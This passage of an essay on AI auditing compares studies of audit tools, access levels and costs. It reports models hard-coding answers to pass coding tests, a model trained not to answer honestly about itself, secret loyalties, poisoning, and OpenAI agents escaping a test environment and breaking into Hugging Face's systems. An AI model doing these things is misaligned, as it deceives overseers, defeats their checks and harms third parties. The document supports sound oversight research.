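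Some effects were large but don't show up in the averages. On one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle (a language model that describes activations). But it did even better with helper-written prompts, succeeding in 15. No white-box tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent could test how it treated them.

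Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent drew the wrong conclusion, or none. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, an SAE picked out features about programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Changing activations to promote honesty made models produce false confessions of faults, which the agent then investigated. A person or a stronger agent might have done better with the same tools, so the low scores don't prove that activations contain little useful information.

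### Why the two studies differ

Searching the training data was decisive in Anthropic's game, but *AuditBench* included no tool for it, so its results can't show whether a team with the data would have done better than 58.0%.

The SAEs also differed. In Anthropic's game, the auditors trained theirs on the data they had received, including the fictional documents, and interpreted each feature by reading the training texts that activated it most, so their SAE was partly a way of searching the data. *AuditBench* used one that the company Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, and the agent could not use it to find the training text that had produced the behaviour.

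Success was also easier in *AuditBench*. The agent needed one correct description among ten guesses, whereas the teams at Anthropic had to find a common cause and nearly all of the 52 errors. The API team noticed several of the model's habits but still failed, and a looser standard might have counted that as a partial success. Some of the behaviours in *AuditBench* were also easy to find. Through ordinary chat, the agent found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17.

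Together, the studies support giving auditors training data and unrestricted use of the model, but they are less clear about the value of reading activations. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box tests mostly missed narrow secret loyalties in the models they studied, while a check of the training data flagged relevant examples.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

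A developer who refuses to share activations might still agree to more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one can replace the other. They trained small neural networks to perform three audit tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each network was given access to, how many queries it received and how many weights it had (which they call compute).

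The first task was to estimate the fairness gap of a classifier $f$, the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,E[f(x) \mid \text{group 1}] - E[f(x) \mid \text{group 0}]\,\right|$$

The next task was to detect whether a developer had answered a query honestly or had substituted the model's response to a different input. For both tasks, the researchers trained more than a thousand small five-input classifiers on synthetic data. The last task was to detect lies in conversations with four language models of 24 to 72 billion weights.

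| Task | More queries or examples | A larger auditing network | More access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger networks | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 |
| Substituted answers | Helps up to about 100 queries | Rarely helps | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Lies | AUC rises by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | AUC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 examples | AUC rises by 0.13 with one layer, 0.01 or less for each further layer |

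The fairness result makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. Suppose an auditor sends 50 queries for each group and gets yes/no answers that are evenly split. The estimated gap then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{50} + \frac{0.25}{50}} = 0.10$$

and halving it by simple counting takes four times as many queries. Activations can help a little, for example by showing how close each answer was to changing, but they don't replace the missing answers.

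Auditors could not detect substituted answers from queries alone, however many they made. A "yes" does not show which input produced it, so the AUC stayed at 0.50, the level of guessing. The activations closest to the input helped because they still contained traces of the input. In the experiment, though, the developer supplied the real activations for the substituted input. A developer who also invented activations would be harder to catch, though inventing a consistent set across many layers is harder than changing one answer.

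In the lie-detection task, training on 100 examples with activations from one layer gave an average AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 examples without activations. Training on 3,000 examples with activations gave 0.98. These figures are for the kind of lies the network had trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUC was 0.99 for those lies but only 0.67 for other kinds. For one kind, in which a model chose a different answer under pressure, results for two of the language models were close to guessing. More training examples often made results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, probably because the network learned details specific to the original kind.

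The figures for small classifiers are a poor guide to how many queries a real audit needs. A network with five inputs has no conversations, tools or system prompt, and its fairness gap is a single number. An auditor of a commercial model also wouldn't have a thousand similar models with known defects to train on. Goyal and colleagues plotted the best of 64 training runs, chosen by their results on the test data, so their curves look somewhat better than an auditor could expect from one attempt. They didn't test access to weights or training data, which seems to have determined which teams succeeded in Anthropic's game.

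Analysts who hold the weights don't face this trade-off. For them, the scarce resource is examples with reliable labels.

### A small team and a released model

Well before these experiments, a small team at IQT Labs tried to audit a language model for practical use. The model was RoBERTa, which Facebook had released in 2019. IQT Labs is part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. RoBERTa was one of three AI tools the lab audited between June 2021 and January 2023, according to its *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*. Fischer's *Interrogating RoBERTa* describes how the team went about it.

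Andrea Brennen, a specialist in human-centred design, and Ryan Ashley, a software engineer with a background in cybersecurity, carried out the group's first audit with legal advice from the law firm BNH.AI. For the RoBERTa audit, they added two data scientists, an engineer with quality assurance experience and a data visualisation expert. BNH.AI advised them again, this time on the tests for bias.

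RoBERTa is only a component, so the team had to invent a use for it before testing it. They imagined an analyst who wants a list of everyone named in a set of documents. The data scientists took 13 English novels, including *The Great Gatsby*, replaced the characters' names with names common in other languages, and measured how many the model still recognised. IQT Labs' *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models* identifies the model in this test as XLM, a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

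The team expected bias but at first found no significant bias in most languages, including Russian, Arabic and Finnish. Performance dropped only when the team tried names in Saisiyat, a language spoken in northern Taiwan. Because the team had tested more than a dozen languages, one bad result could have been chance, so it looked for a cause. It found that the model seemed to recognise names more by typical groups of letters than by context. Adding "son" to the Spanish name Sofía made the model recognise it more reliably, and adding three Saisiyat characters made the model recognise it less reliably. This follow-up is better evidence than the original drop in performance because the team could predict the effect of each change.

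The team tried only a tiny fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages and had no systematic way of choosing the next one. With counts of each language in the training data, it might have tried rare languages such as Saisiyat sooner.

For the security part of the audit, Ashley examined software that people commonly use with RoBERTa. IQT lists two vulnerabilities in Jupyter, a program data scientists use to write and run code, among the audit's findings. The cybersecurity case study in IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa* series describes a discovery that took seven weeks to resolve. An audit of the model's weights alone would have missed it because the fault was in the surrounding software.

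The ethical part of the audit was the hardest. Brennen compared it to evaluating "the ethical implications of a hammer", and expected the group to audit complete tools in future. Such audits also take a lot of work, and teams typically perform them once and then discard them, according to Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, two of whom are from IQT Labs. These researchers have published software for repeating a name-recognition audit on other products while keeping the test data secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass.

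### Time, money and secure rooms

IQT Labs examined RoBERTa without needing permission, because the weights were public. When a developer keeps a model private, an auditor has to negotiate how long the audit lasts, where it takes place and what the report may contain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to standardise such audits and tell readers how far to trust the results. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

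| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access to the model and its records | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; 300,000–600,000 dollars | Prompts to several versions, with and without filters; token scores; some internal information | Deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out |
| 2 | Several months; 1 million dollars or more | Some internals; samples of logs; subsets of the training data; interviews with staff | Problems in anything the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
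| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, with full white-box access; training data; detailed logs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Weights, data and deployment settings, with tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for leading AI models in general, and want the most advanced developers to move up to level 2 soon. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 could be achieved immediately. They expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, with investment in protecting companies' secrets, and thought the higher levels might take until 2027.

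A team that receives a model's code, data and weights has some level 3 access, but this doesn't amount to level 3 assurance. The team may know nothing about other models the company runs or how managers decide whether a model is safe to release. It also has to trust that the files are the right ones.

The subsets of training data at level 2 could be too small to include rare documents. If 250 documents can change a model's behaviour, a random 1% of the corpus would contain two or three of them on average, and none about 8% of the time. If the developer chooses the subset, the team can't calculate these odds.

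Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the company, and to wait for a set period before moving between audit work and jobs in the industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They say someone other than the audited company should pay for audits at level 3 and above.

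### Who decides what auditors see?

These proposals are much more demanding than the terms of a prominent recent review. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, then investigated the agents' behaviour. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions, which the two sides had agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

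Six days is less than the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues allow for an audit at their lowest level. Without the main model, the researchers could not rerun the events with one detail changed, which is often the best way to establish a cause. The right to redact also makes the published report harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. An independent person who had seen both versions could tell readers which it was without revealing the passage.

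OpenAI had no reporting duty that required it to accept more. Goyal and colleagues note that California's advanced AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report only a narrow class of critical incidents, and that this incident did not qualify.

Some companies have since turned to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic announced such a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Goyal and colleagues expect a few embedded evaluators to have extensive access, while a larger group of outside auditors has less access but more independence. An evaluator who depends on the company for workspace, system access and perhaps a fee may hesitate to publish bad news. In October, Reuters reported a dispute over how much of such independent reviews should become public.

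Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving fuller access. Activations and training records can contain trade secrets and personal data. According to Goyal and colleagues, even people who can only send prompts have extracted training data from models, worked out details of their design and used their answers to train competing models. Sharing weights is riskier still, because a developer can't take them back once someone has copied them.

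Auditors argue that they can't check a company's claims using only what it chooses to publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that published test results rarely give the exact test conditions, and that readers can't tell whether the company softened or left out unfavourable findings. The auditors in Anthropic's game also faced a model that had learned not to answer honestly about itself, so they needed a source of information other than its answers.

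Auditors can sometimes get what they need without taking a copy of the training data. The team without SAEs only had to search the data and read the matching documents, which it could have done on the developer's computers. This would protect most of the corpus, but the developer could see what the auditors suspected, and the auditors would have to check separately that the corpus was complete.
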